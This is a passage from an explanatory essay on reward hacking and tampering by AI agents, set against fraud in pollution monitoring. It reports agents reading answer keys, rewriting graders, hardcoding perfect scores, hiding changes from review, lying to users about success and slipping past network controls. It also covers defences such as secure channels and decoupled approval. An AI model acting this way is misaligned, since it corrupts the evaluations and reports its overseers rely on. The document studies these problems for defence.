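These figures show that a polite request did little in that experiment, but they don't show how often models cheat in general. Neither does a collection of labelled runs that METR has published, which contains 103 runs in which models cheated without any prompting. In one, a model had to make a training program run faster and instead submitted the reference model as its own result. METR found these runs by searching for odd scores and suspicious words, and warns against treating their frequency as a base rate.

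METR's next large report, from May 2026, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some apparently successful runs on long tasks involved cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Rogero cites the May report's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack, without being asked to, in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code. It often tried to get the grading criteria out of the testing software. Stealing the criteria is gaming rather than tampering, because the tests still measure the submitted program.

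The largest recent comparison, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, Center for AI Safety, 2026), tested nine agents in ten categories of work. In most tasks, the context makes clear that the agent should work independently, but a planted clue leads to forbidden help. For example, an agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating only if it tries to read the file, not if it just notices the clue.

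Average cheating rates across the categories ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. After seven of its designs were rejected in a protein design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submitted work, then opened that work with its next command.

Nearly everything CheatBench measures is gaming, since reading an answer key doesn't alter the grader. No prompt told the agents to cheat, but the researchers created the opportunities, so the rates measure how often agents cheat when they have the chance, not how often such chances arise. Task wording also matters a good deal. An earlier chess prompt had asked agents to beat the best current chess algorithms, and an agent could reasonably have thought this allowed it to use a chess program. When Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to demonstrate their chess ability against other players, cheating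 fell sharply. Reminders to work independently also often reduced cheating in CheatBench, and did so more than METR's similar requests had, although Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when reminded.

AI agents can also find answers without planted clues. Rogero reports that the coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a software benchmark. The auditor judged that the agent had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts. Whether that is cheating depends on the request, because a programmer who wants a bug fixed may welcome a published fix. It still makes the benchmark score misleading, because readers take the score as a measure of the agent's own skill.

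### The tests and the grading code

In another of METR's cases, a model replaced the evaluator with a program that accepted every submission. This was tampering because the verdict no longer depended on the work. Houlamy and colleagues also describe an agent that disabled a failing check in the code it was supposed to repair.

Some apparent tampering could be an honest attempt at repair. In ImpossibleBench, an earlier benchmark, the tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Agents did pass, some by rewriting the tests. But as Phan and colleagues point out, an agent that notices a contradiction may fix the test and say so. Li Sen in Xi'an and a plant manager who reports a broken monitor and recalibrates it have both changed the equipment, but a regulator would treat them very differently.

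Even fairly small models can edit a grader. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked TinyLlama and a version of Qwen to improve a machine learning program's score. The evaluation script was in the same folder, and the models could edit it. The instructions didn't suggest touching the evaluation, but the models changed the script in half of all episodes. The researchers logged no attempts to read the held-out test data in the same runs. When they scored the episodes with a protected copy of the script, the edits no longer affected the result.

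It's unclear how much of this was deliberate. The study counts any change to how the script calculates or reports the score, and a weak model may rewrite a file without understanding what it is for. Each model also ran under two agent set-ups, so a rate of exactly half may mean that one set-up changed the script nearly every time and the other hardly ever did. Still, sensor tampering does not require intent, and the reported scores tended to be higher than the true ones.

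By contrast, stronger agents gained little from cheating on well-protected tasks. In *OWE-Bench*, 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) contained an unprompted attempt to exploit the grading or the task. One model tried to hide forbidden changes by editing a program that collected its changes for review. Tampering never raised a score, because the graders used their own clean copies of the code. Exploiting the tasks themselves helped little. In computer-aided design tasks, for example, programs that returned stored copies of the public models scored only slightly above the baseline.

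An agent can corrupt its score through the files it submits, even when the grader runs on a separate machine. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a task in which the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agent could not touch the verifier, but it submitted a proof file that switched off the check the verifier relied on, and received full marks for a proof that did not work. This is the same kind of sensor tampering as putting the picture in front of the camera.

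Benchmarks are often much easier to exploit than that. Houlamy and colleagues report that an automated auditor called BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving their tasks. Its designers built it to look for weaknesses, so the result shows how much tampering and gaming was possible but provides little evidence of how often ordinary agents try.

### The stored score, and the versions that inherit it

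A language model usually works inside a harness, a program that sends it instructions, runs its commands and records what happens. Some developers now build self-improving agents, which repeatedly rewrite their own harness. Each new version attempts a set of tasks, and the system keeps versions that score well as starting points for further changes. The code that the agent rewrites can include the code that measures and records its score.

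*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives an example of a code change in which most edits are harmless, but two lines replace the calculated accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before the program saves it. The tasks and tests may not have been tampered with at all. The equivalent for air pollution is an official who edits the figure in the database.

To see whether AI systems interfere with their own scores in practice, researchers had a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read every change in the runs published in the original papers on four self-improving systems and on ScientistOne, an automated research system that modifies its workspace but not its own harness. The systems' developers had been trying to improve performance, not to produce tampering.

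| System | Iterations with a suspected case | Where cases were concentrated | Cases still present in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Running the agent (42%) | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | Evaluation (59%) | 5.2 on average |
| DGM | 63.1% | Recording (30%) | 3.5 on average |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | Running the agent (41%) | 1.0 on average |
| AFlow | 18.3% | Evaluation (38%) | 0.3 on average |

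The last column is the most worrying. In HyperAgents and DGM, some changes made in the first ten iterations were still there 80 to 100 iterations later. Selection probably helps to preserve them. If an edit inflates the score, the system is more likely to keep the version that contains it, and its descendants inherit the inflated score without having to tamper again. It is as if each new head of a monitoring station inherited a blocked sampler, and the ministry copied the stations whose air appeared cleanest.

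The percentages in the table probably overestimate sensor tampering, because only some of what the audit calls "harness tampering" distorts a score. The audit uses the term for anything that breaks one of seven obligations, including attributing a result to the wrong source or exceeding permissions.

The auditor, Luna, also makes mistakes. When the researchers planted examples, it found 74.9% of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a change containing ten harmless edits would have about a 48% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.937¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent. Ordinary edits should cause fewer false alarms, because the planted harmless edits were deliberately similar to the bad ones. Even so, the ranking of the systems and the persistence of early changes are more informative than the exact rates.

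### The people and models who judge

The judge of an AI agent's work is often a person or a second model trained to imitate one. An agent can please the judge without doing better work, which is gaming as long as the judge's standards stay the same. It becomes tampering when the agent changes how the judge decides. The nearest parallel in pollution monitoring is a city that gives other contracts to the firm running its monitors.

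OpenAI had an odd case of gaming a model judge. Rogero describes how the company trained a reward model, an AI system that supplies rewards, to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Language models trained on those scores began to mention them, and OpenAI used some of the resulting answers to train further models, which strengthened the habit. Training favoured whatever scored well, and presumably no model planned to exploit this bias.

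Other behaviour looks more like an attempt to influence a particular judge. Phan and colleagues mention a training run that Anthropic rolled back after its agents learned to address reviewers their instructions never mentioned. The agents had also learned to fill their answers with disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. Adding the disclaimers is gaming, but writing to a reviewer is closer to tampering if the message affects the reviewer's verdict and not just what the reviewer knows about the work.

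OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, tested whose preferences o3 would follow. They trained it to hold certain beliefs about what users, developers and the grading program each preferred. Rogero reports that when human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on. Because the researchers supplied the beliefs, the experiment doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

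Users also act as judges when they decide whether a piece of work is finished. The company Transluce studied transcripts of people working with coding agents and looked for agents that lied about succeeding or weakened monitoring and review. Both were common, according to Rogero, and Transluce classed nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe. Lying to a user about a test result is like sending the ministry a false figure. Because nobody set up these sessions as an experiment, they are better evidence about everyday use than a benchmark with planted answers.

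Asking an agent about its conduct afterwards is not a reliable check. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on tasks such as finding hidden strings of text in simulated computer systems. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic all tried to get around the rules of AISI's cybersecurity tests, and that GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%. When AISI later asked the models about it, they called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

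Models are often open about their cheating. In Thaman's study, models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of the shortcuts they took, usually by saying that the shortcut was quicker or more practical. Unlike Li Sen's subordinates, who went back to delete the surveillance footage, many of these models wrote down what they were doing as if it were ordinary problem-solving.

### Do more capable agents tamper more?

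Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a theory of when gaming would be expected to escalate. They apply Holmström and Milgrom's result about workers to AI and prove that, under their assumptions, an agent with limited effort will put too little of it into qualities the evaluation misses.

They then conjecture that an agent above some level of capability will also put effort into degrading the evaluation. They call gaming a fixed evaluation the Goodhart regime and degrading the evaluation itself the Campbell regime, after the social scientist Donald Campbell. They argue that honest work on a task has diminishing returns, so an agent with plenty of effort to spare may eventually gain more from weakening the evaluation.

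A simple example, not from their paper, shows how a threshold can arise. Suppose that e units of effort on real work add 2√e to the score, and each unit spent on degrading the evaluation adds 0.1. The next unit of real work then adds about 1/√e, which falls to 0.1 at 100 units, so an agent starts degrading the evaluation only if it has more than 100 units. An agent with 64 units puts them all into real work, because even the last unit adds about 0.125. An agent with 225 units puts 100 into real work and 125 into degrading the evaluation. Its score is 20 + 12.5 = 32.5, compared with 30 if it had put all its effort into real work, but the true quality of its work is 20, the same as for an agent with 100 units.

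In this example, extra ability above the threshold raises the score but doesn't benefit the overseer. Wang and Huang expect manipulation to become more rewarding as agents improve, which could leave the overseer worse off. If each unit of manipulation earned 0.125, the stronger agent would put only 64 units into real work, and the true quality would fall to 16. They call this possibility a capability trap.

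Wang and Huang say they have not proved any of this. A proof would have to show that the net benefit of manipulation keeps rising with ability, which depends on details they leave open. They also use "degrading" to mean producing work that is harder to assess, not editing the evaluator's code. Most of the tampering described above is that kind of editing, so it tests the conjecture only indirectly.

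Atinafu and Cohen's small models edited the grader with very little ability, which seems to count against a threshold. But an unprotected script is extremely easy to change. If a unit of manipulation earned 1 instead of 0.1, the threshold in the example would drop from 100 to 1. The conjecture could therefore survive, but only if the threshold depends on how well the overseer protects the evaluation, in which case we can't find it by studying capability alone.

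The evidence, which Rogero reviews study by study, is mixed on whether stronger models cheat more often. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same general pattern, except among Claude models. SpecBench, a test of long coding tasks, found less reward hacking in more capable models. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In OWE-Bench, a model in the middle of the ranking had the highest rate of attempted cheating, 5.3%.

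CheatBench gives mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models, and were less likely to cheat after finding one. But Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models in the main comparison, had the lowest cheating rate. Training may matter more than ability. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base, and the one trained mainly by reinforcement learning took shortcuts in 13.9% of cases, against 0.6% for the other. This suggests that reinforcement learning contributed, but doesn't establish it as the cause, because the models differed in all their later training.

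Thaman's harder tasks suggest that models cheat more when honest solutions take more work, an explanation that fits more of these results. Thaman raised the median number of tool calls in successful honest solutions from 12 to 23 and left the available shortcuts unchanged. All 13 models cheated more. The two Claude models that had never cheated did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases, though increases that small could be chance, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. Similarly, Chinese cities with dirtier air underreported their pollution more.

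On this account, whether an agent cheats depends on how hard the honest route is compared with the shortcut. A stronger agent finds a given task easier and so has less reason to cheat on it, but it also finds shortcuts that a weaker agent would miss, and developers give it harder tasks. Studies could therefore find that cheating rises or falls with capability, depending on which effects dominate, and they do disagree in this way.

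It is clearer that stronger agents cheat in more elaborate ways. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking *BrowseComp*, a benchmark of hard questions that agents answer by searching the web, and then looked for the encoded answers. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents got past network controls and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, while looking for material related to their tasks. A weakness that was harmless when a benchmark was created can therefore become serious later, as *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) warns. Anthropic has also said that reducing reward hacking in training gets harder as models advance.

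None of these studies measures how much effort agents spend on making their work hard to assess, which is the subject of Wang and Huang's conjecture. METR's May 2026 report comes closest, because it covers concealment as well as cheating. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking extreme actions to gain long-term power. The deception came mostly from agents that were struggling, whereas the conjecture predicts it from agents with effort to spare.

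## Removing the opportunity or the motive to tamper

Li Sen had the opportunity to put cotton in a sampler because Li could get into the station, and a motive because Xi'an ranked its districts on the readings. An overseer can remove the opportunity by putting the sensor out of the agent's reach, or the motive by arranging the reward so that a corrupted reading earns nothing. China's regulators have mostly tried to keep officials away from the equipment. A US rule for power plants and a training method for AI systems leave the sensor within reach and are meant to remove the benefit of tampering.

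### What automatic reporting changed

When a Chinese city joined the automatic network, all its stations began reporting to Beijing in real time on the same day, and that day differed from city to city. Greenstone and colleagues used this to measure how much false reporting the switch had stopped. They compared PM10 figures from just before and just after each city's switch, using 654 stations in 123 cities. A change in reporting does not make a city's air a third dirtier overnight, so a sudden jump on that date suggests that the earlier figures were too low.

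The average jump was 35 micrograms per cubic metre, but it was 28 in the first wave of cities and 65 in the second. Cities could switch before the government's deadline, and one that had been tampering with its readings might have switched in a season when the air was clearing anyway, to make its jump smaller. Among the 84 cities that waited for the deadline, the jump was 57, so the overall average may well be too low.

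The researchers also checked whether the air had really got worse. Neither satellite measurements of haze nor readings from US consulates in five Chinese cities jumped at the switch, and the stricter rules on missing hours could not explain the jump in reported PM10. The comparison between pollutants is stronger evidence of tampering. The central government judged cities by an index that depended on PM10 more than 90% of the time, so officials had little to gain from understating the other pollutants in it. At the switch, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide by an amount too small to distinguish from zero. Local bureaus had sent in all three figures by the same route, but only the PM10 figures were badly wrong.

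Cities that automated on 1 January 2013 were still reporting clearly higher PM10 seven to twelve months later, relative to cities that had not yet switched. The standard deviation of monthly figures also rose by about 42%, as one would expect if officials had been trimming the figures for the worst days. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) describes the manipulation as widespread rather than concentrated in a few cities. Residents seem to have noticed the change too, as online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled. But the government was publicising air pollution at the same time, and the study cannot separate the two influences.

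All this came from securing only the link between the instrument and the database. Xi'an's stations were also automatic, and in 2016 they sent the central government prompt, unedited readings, but cotton had filtered the air before the instruments measured it.

### Keeping people away from the sensor

*Air monitor stations growing independent* (Zheng and Ma, 2016) reported in October 2016 that the ministry next planned to transfer all 1,436 national stations from provincial, city and county bureaus to companies that answer directly to the central government. Preparations were complete at 92% of the stations.

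This changed less than it may seem, at least in Xi'an, because a private company already maintained the Chang'an station when Li Sen and the subordinates got past its lock, password and cameras. Fisman and colleagues found that putting companies in charge also gives cities someone new to influence.

*Watchdog strengthens monitoring protection* (Hou, 2020) reported that more than 3,000 company employees maintained the national network's air and water stations. Many of them presumably had a legitimate reason to open the equipment, and so could have tampered with it as Li Sen did. A regulation that took effect in January 2026 calls for more automation, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on ecological environment monitoring* (2025), and CGTN (2026) reports a government target of cutting manual involvement in key national monitoring operations by 70% by 2030.

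If fewer people can visit air monitors, fewer should be able to stuff cotton into them. But a monitor can't be sealed, because its intake has to stay open to the city's air, and an official can spray that air from the street with a mist cannon.

AI researchers call the equivalent policy boxing, which means isolating the agent from whatever produces its feedback and adding barriers or tripwires. Kumar and colleagues point out that developers often do this already. A simulated game keeps its score outside the game world, and robotics laboratories often keep the robot physically apart from the computers that calculate its rewards. Another option is to train only on data collected before the agent started acting, which leaves it little or nothing to tamper with. But the researchers expect developers in practice to alternate between collecting data, training and deployment, which lets the agent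 influence each new round of data.

Boxes also have an intake, since something from the agent has to reach the grader. The proof file in BenchShield that switched off its own check entered this way. Isolation is hardest when the feedback comes from people. A robot that stacks crates can work without meeting its supervisor, but a personal assistant has to talk to the user whose satisfaction it is trained on, and everything it says may change the user's ratings.

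More capable agents find shortcuts that weaker ones miss, so safeguards that stop one agent from tampering may not stop its successor. This is the main argument for also trying to remove the motive.

### Making a missing reading expensive

The crudest way to interfere with a monitor is to stop it from reporting. Whether this benefits the tamperer depends on how the overseer responds to the missing data.

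Suppose a city's PM10 is 100 for half the day and 200 for the other half, so the true average is 150. Under China's old minimum of 12 hours of data per day, a bureau could drop the dirty half and report 100. Under the newer 20-hour minimum, it could still drop the four worst hours and report 140. But if the regulator fills each missing hour with a high value, say 250, dropping those four hours raises the average to about 158, which is worse for the bureau than reporting all the data.

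The United States treats power plants in roughly this way. Most plants that burn fossil fuels must continuously measure the carbon dioxide, nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide in their smokestacks and report hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The plants install and maintain these monitors themselves, so they have ample opportunity to tamper with them. Many also belong to cap-and-trade programmes, in which a plant needs an allowance for every ton it emits, so overstating its emissions costs it money.

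When a monitor produces no valid reading for an hour, Part 75 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations obliges the plant to fill the gap by formula. The formula depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's availability, roughly the share of operating hours for which it has produced valid data. For sulphur dioxide, eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* gives these steps:

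| Monitor availability | Length of gap | Value for each missing hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours just before and after |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average, or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours if higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours just before and after |
| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | That average, or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours if higher |
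| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | Any | The maximum potential concentration |

A hypothetical plant's sulphur dioxide concentration is usually 100 parts per million, with a 90th percentile of 180 and a maximum potential concentration of 1,000. If its monitor has a good record and fails for two days, the plant reports 180 for all 48 hours. If the monitor's availability has fallen below 80%, the plant reports 1,000, ten times its normal level.

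The rule applies to missed tests as well as missing readings. A plant has to test its monitor regularly, and if it misses a deadline, the readings generally stop counting as valid even though the monitor is still running. EPA's *Frequent Questions About Quality-Assurance Requirements During the COVID-19 National Emergency* says this gives operators a "strong incentive" to do the tests.

That document exists because the rule applies equally to sabotage and bad luck. In April 2020, when testing contractors could not get into many plants, the EPA temporarily let operators keep reporting their measured emissions after a missed test. Without the exemption, the plants would have had to report pollution they had not emitted. The steps in the table are a similar compromise, lenient toward the brief faults that any machine has and strict toward a monitor that is often out of action.

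EPA (2021) counted how often plants needed substitute values. Only 0.6% of the data was missing or invalid across 3,963 generating units and 181 million operating hours from 2015 to 2019. This low rate is consistent with gaps being expensive, but there is no comparison group of plants that could leave gaps for free. About 42% of the substituted hours fell into the category most likely to overstate emissions, so plants do pay for long or frequent failures.

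The missing-data rule is weak against short gaps. Suppose the plant above runs all 8,760 hours of a year. For 438 of them, in stretches of no more than 24 hours, it switches off the monitor and lets its emissions rise to 900. The monitor's availability stays at 95%, and the formula fills each gap with the average of the clean hours on either side, which is 100. If the gas flow is constant, the plant reports 29% less sulphur dioxide than it emitted. That would be illegal, but the missing-data rule alone would not make it unprofitable. This kind of tampering can't have been common, because plants substituted only 0.9% of their sulphur dioxide data in those years.

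The bigger limitation is that the rule covers missing readings but not false ones. A plant gains nothing by disabling its monitor if the gap is long, but it can still gain as much as before by making the monitor read low, as long as it passes its tests.

An AI developer also has to choose how to score a run when the grader crashes. Suppose a coding agent can solve 60% of its tasks and can make the test program crash on the other 40%. If the developer leaves crashed runs out of the average, the agent's pass rate is 100%. If the developer scores a crash as a failure, the rate is 60%, and causing crashes earns nothing. Some runs will lose points to network faults the agent didn't cause, but this only adds a little noise to training, whereas a power plant has to pay when its monitor fails by accident.

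### Judging an action that the agent did not take

A more ambitious method, decoupled approval, aims to make even a false reading worthless to the agent. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents the theory behind the method and tests of it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is vulnerable to tampering because the feedback on an action comes through the world that the action has already changed. If the agent tampers, the tampering has already corrupted the only feedback on it.

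One cure is for the agent to describe each action before taking it and wait while a supervisor scores the proposal. The score is then in place before any tampering can happen, much as a planning office approves a building before anyone digs. But a supervisor can't keep up with an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour. Decoupled approval gets a similar benefit without the wait:

1. The agent observes its situation.
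2. It draws two actions from its current policy, independently of each other. It will carry out one of them. The other is the query, which it will only ask about. By chance, they may be the same.
3. It carries out the chosen action, and the world changes.
4. The supervisor scores the query according to how good it would have been to do that in the original situation, long-term consequences included. This score is the approval.
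5. The score reaches the training program, possibly corrupted by what the agent did in step 3.
6. The program makes the query more or less likely in future, in proportion to the score. It does not adjust the agent for the action that it carried out.

An example in the paper's appendix has two possible actions. Honest work deserves an approval of 1, while tampering deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. In ordinary training, the agent gets feedback on the action it took, so honest work scores 1 and tampering scores 0 + 10 = 10, which makes the agent more likely to tamper.

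Now suppose that the agent uses decoupled approval and is equally likely to pick either action. Four combinations are possible, each a quarter of the time:

| Carried out | Query | True approval | Bonus | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | Honest work | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest work | Tampering | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest work | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 0 | 10 | 10 |

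The average observed score is (1 + 11) ÷ 2 = 6 when the query is honest work and (0 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5 when it is tampering. The difference of 1 equals the margin by which the supervisor prefers honest work.

The odds don't have to be even. If the agent does honest work with probability h, the bonus arrives with probability 1 − h whatever the query is, and so adds 10(1 − h) to both averages. In the simplest kind of training, the average push towards honest work at each step is proportional to

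h(1 − h) × (average score for honest work − average score for tampering).

The bonus appears in both terms and cancels, leaving h(1 − h) × 1. At even odds this is 0.25, a small push in the right direction, whereas ordinary training gives 0.25 × (1 − 10) = −2.25, a strong push in the wrong one. Uesato and colleagues prove the result for any number of actions. The probabilities of the queries must add up to 1, so a bonus that raises every score equally can't, on average, make any query more likely.

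The bonus's effect cancels only on average. In the last row of the table, the agent tampers, happens to ask about tampering, and gets a score of 10. On that step, training makes tampering more likely. Because the bottom two rows together correct this only over many steps, a large bonus makes learning noisier.

This protection works even if the supervisor doesn't notice the tampering or know that tampering is possible. Unlike a lock, it therefore doesn't weaken simply because an agent finds a trick that nobody foresaw.

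The analogy fails for officials here, because decoupling would not remove their motive to tamper. Suppose the ministry asked a mayor for two plans, let the mayor carry out one, and paid a bonus based on its assessment of the other. If blocking a monitor adds 10 points to every assessment, the mayor gains 10 points by blocking it, whichever plan the ministry assesses. Decoupling works in training because the program uses the scores only to choose between queries, and the agent never collects the total. An AI system that pursued the highest possible total and understood how it was produced would have the same motive as the mayor. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent could still have a reason to tamper after training that had successfully prevented tampering.

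### When the bonus is not the same for everything

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every query. The paper calls this "additive query-independent" corruption and describes the assumption as too strong for many real settings.

It fails if tampering raises only the scores given to tampering. A coding agent might, for example, leave a note persuading the reviewer that editing test files is good practice. In the example, honest work would then always score 1, while tampering would score 10 if the agent had just tampered and 0 otherwise. At even odds, honest work averages 1 and tampering averages 5, so training favours tampering.

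In this case, the result depends on how often the agent tampers at the start. If it tampers 5% of the time, a query about tampering scores 0.5 on average, which is less than 1, so training makes tampering rarer. Above 10%, training makes it more common. Uesato and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that a similar guarantee holds more generally if tampering is rare enough at first. If it does, locks on the sensor help decoupling work by keeping early tampering rare.

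Tampering can also replace the score instead of adding to it, as when an agent edits a grader so that it always returns 10. In the example, honest work then averages 5.5 and tampering averages 5. Honest work still scores higher, but by half the margin, and the margin shrinks towards zero as tampering becomes more frequent, because the scores carry less information.

The method protects the supervisor's judgement from corruption, but it also needs that judgement to be good. The supervisor has to evaluate an action that the agent may never have taken, without seeing what it would have led to. A regulator would have to assess a city's clean-air plan on paper, without considering the air itself. The supervisor of a coding agent would have to judge a proposed change without running it, which gives up the most useful evidence about code.

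### The test in REALab

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues built for studying tampering. The agent's feedback is the distance between two blocks on the floor. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading too.

In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each in a large room. It can also stand on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number shown by the blocks ever differed by more than 10 from the number the feedback program had written. "Return" is the true score, which counts only apples.

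| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a tampering detector as penalty | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
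| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Secure channel, with the detector | 2% | 14.4 |
| Imitating a demonstrator, secure channel | 8% | 14.0 |
| Imitation while the agent mostly acts for itself, secure channel | 8% | 14.0 |

With ordinary reward, the agent went straight for the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, tampered no more often than an agent whose reward came through a secure channel. That agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is probably a fair estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident.

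Approval alone produced much of the improvement. In the approval arms, the agent tried only to do well on the current step, so it had no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks. With approval but no decoupling, it gathered apples until it came across a block, threw the block to get a high reading, and went back to the apples. Decoupling eliminated most of the remaining tampering.

Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action and usually picks the highest, needs an extra correction because the agent's preferences shift during training. When the agent favours tampering, it tends both to tamper and to ask about tampering, so queries about tampering coincide with the bonus too often. The correction gives more weight to queries the agent was unlikely to make. In the two-action example above, over 100 runs from random starting points, Q-learning with the correction favoured honest work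 more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. It did so in 15 runs without the correction and in none without decoupling.

The detector was a neural network trained on examples of tampering and honest behaviour. It caught every tampering episode by an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that had trained against it learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The discussion of punishment covers why penalties teach evasion.

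Each figure is an average over two training runs with different random seeds, with 5,000 test episodes. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between seeds, except under ordinary reward, where they varied by 20 points across three seeds. The gap between 78% and 84% is therefore not evidence that the detector made things worse. The gap between 18% and 6% is more reliable, though two runs is a small sample. The two policy-gradient returns, 13.4 and 13.7, are too close to tell apart.

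A second task, Seek-Avoid, shows that decoupling isn't always needed. The agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, and the approval signal came from a network that the researchers had trained to avoid tampering. Agents trained on ordinary reward tampered in 68% of episodes and had a return of 1.6. Agents trained on approval, decoupled or not, tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, and plain approval with policy gradients had the highest return, 14.4. The researchers also generated 1,000 small random worlds. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval came within 20% of the supervisor's score in all of them, while plain approval did so in 35%.

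These results are encouraging about the mechanism, but the test conditions were easy. The supervisor was a neural network that had already mastered the task, and it answered queries throughout about 100 million steps of training, which no human could do. The blocks also had nothing to do with the apples. Kumar and colleagues report that when they put the blocks too far away, agents never discovered that tampering was possible, so they had to adjust the distance. They consider a method that tampers in REALab unfit for real use, but caution that a method that passes may still tamper elsewhere.

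### Rewarding what the agent believes

Everitt and colleagues (2021) discuss belief-based rewards as another way to remove the motive. These rewards depend on what the agent believes about the world, given everything it has seen and done, instead of on its latest observation. In their grid of diamonds, an agent that has put a picture of a diamond in front of its own sensors knows that the goal area is still empty, so it gets no reward for the picture. It also has a reason to keep its sensors accurate, since it needs them to find real diamonds.

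This only works if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the training program can read them. If training rewards the agent for believing that the goal area is full, the agent may learn to believe this even when it is false. The beliefs therefore have to come from a separate process that rewards accurate prediction, and the developer needs some way to check them. A ministry can't pay officials according to what they privately believe about the air. In Xi'an that would have been a good measure, because Li Sen and the director both knew that the district was no cleaner.

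## Independent second measurements

A regulator that doubts a reading can measure the air again with equipment that the officials don't control. How much this helps depends on how many measurements there are and whether a single act or fault could spoil several of them.

### Why one reading can't correct itself

In the 2017 paper that defined the corruption function, Everitt and colleagues also asked how well an agent can learn when it sees only observed rewards. The agent moves among a number of states, such as the rooms of a house, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. They measured a learning method by its regret, the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knew everything from the start. They proved that if any corruption is possible, every method's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst method, so no method can guarantee good results.

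The proof pairs each world with one in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r, so a state with a true reward of 0.9 in one world has 0.1 in the other. The corruption function also differs, so that the agent sees the same rewards in both worlds. Since the agent can't tell the two worlds apart, it behaves the same way in both. If it collects a true reward of 80 over 100 steps in one, it collects 20 in the other.

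The house robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower can't tell from what it has observed whether that reward is corrupt. It could guess that water has short-circuited its sensor and go and bake cakes instead, but the reward for baking might be the corrupt one.

An overseer can usually rule out some kinds of corruption, so the 2017 paper assumes that at most q states are corrupt and that the designers may have made certain others safe, as a laboratory might be. Even then, an agent that maximises observed reward can fail almost completely, and so can one that treats observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward. With ten states outside the safe set, each agent loses, in the worst case, an average of 0.9 out of a possible 1 per step over a long run.

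In ordinary reinforcement learning, every state is "self-observing", meaning the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a corrupt state shows a high reward, no reading from another state can contradict it. Similarly, if a factory's only emissions monitor is its own, no independent reading can contradict a false one.

### How many measurements are enough

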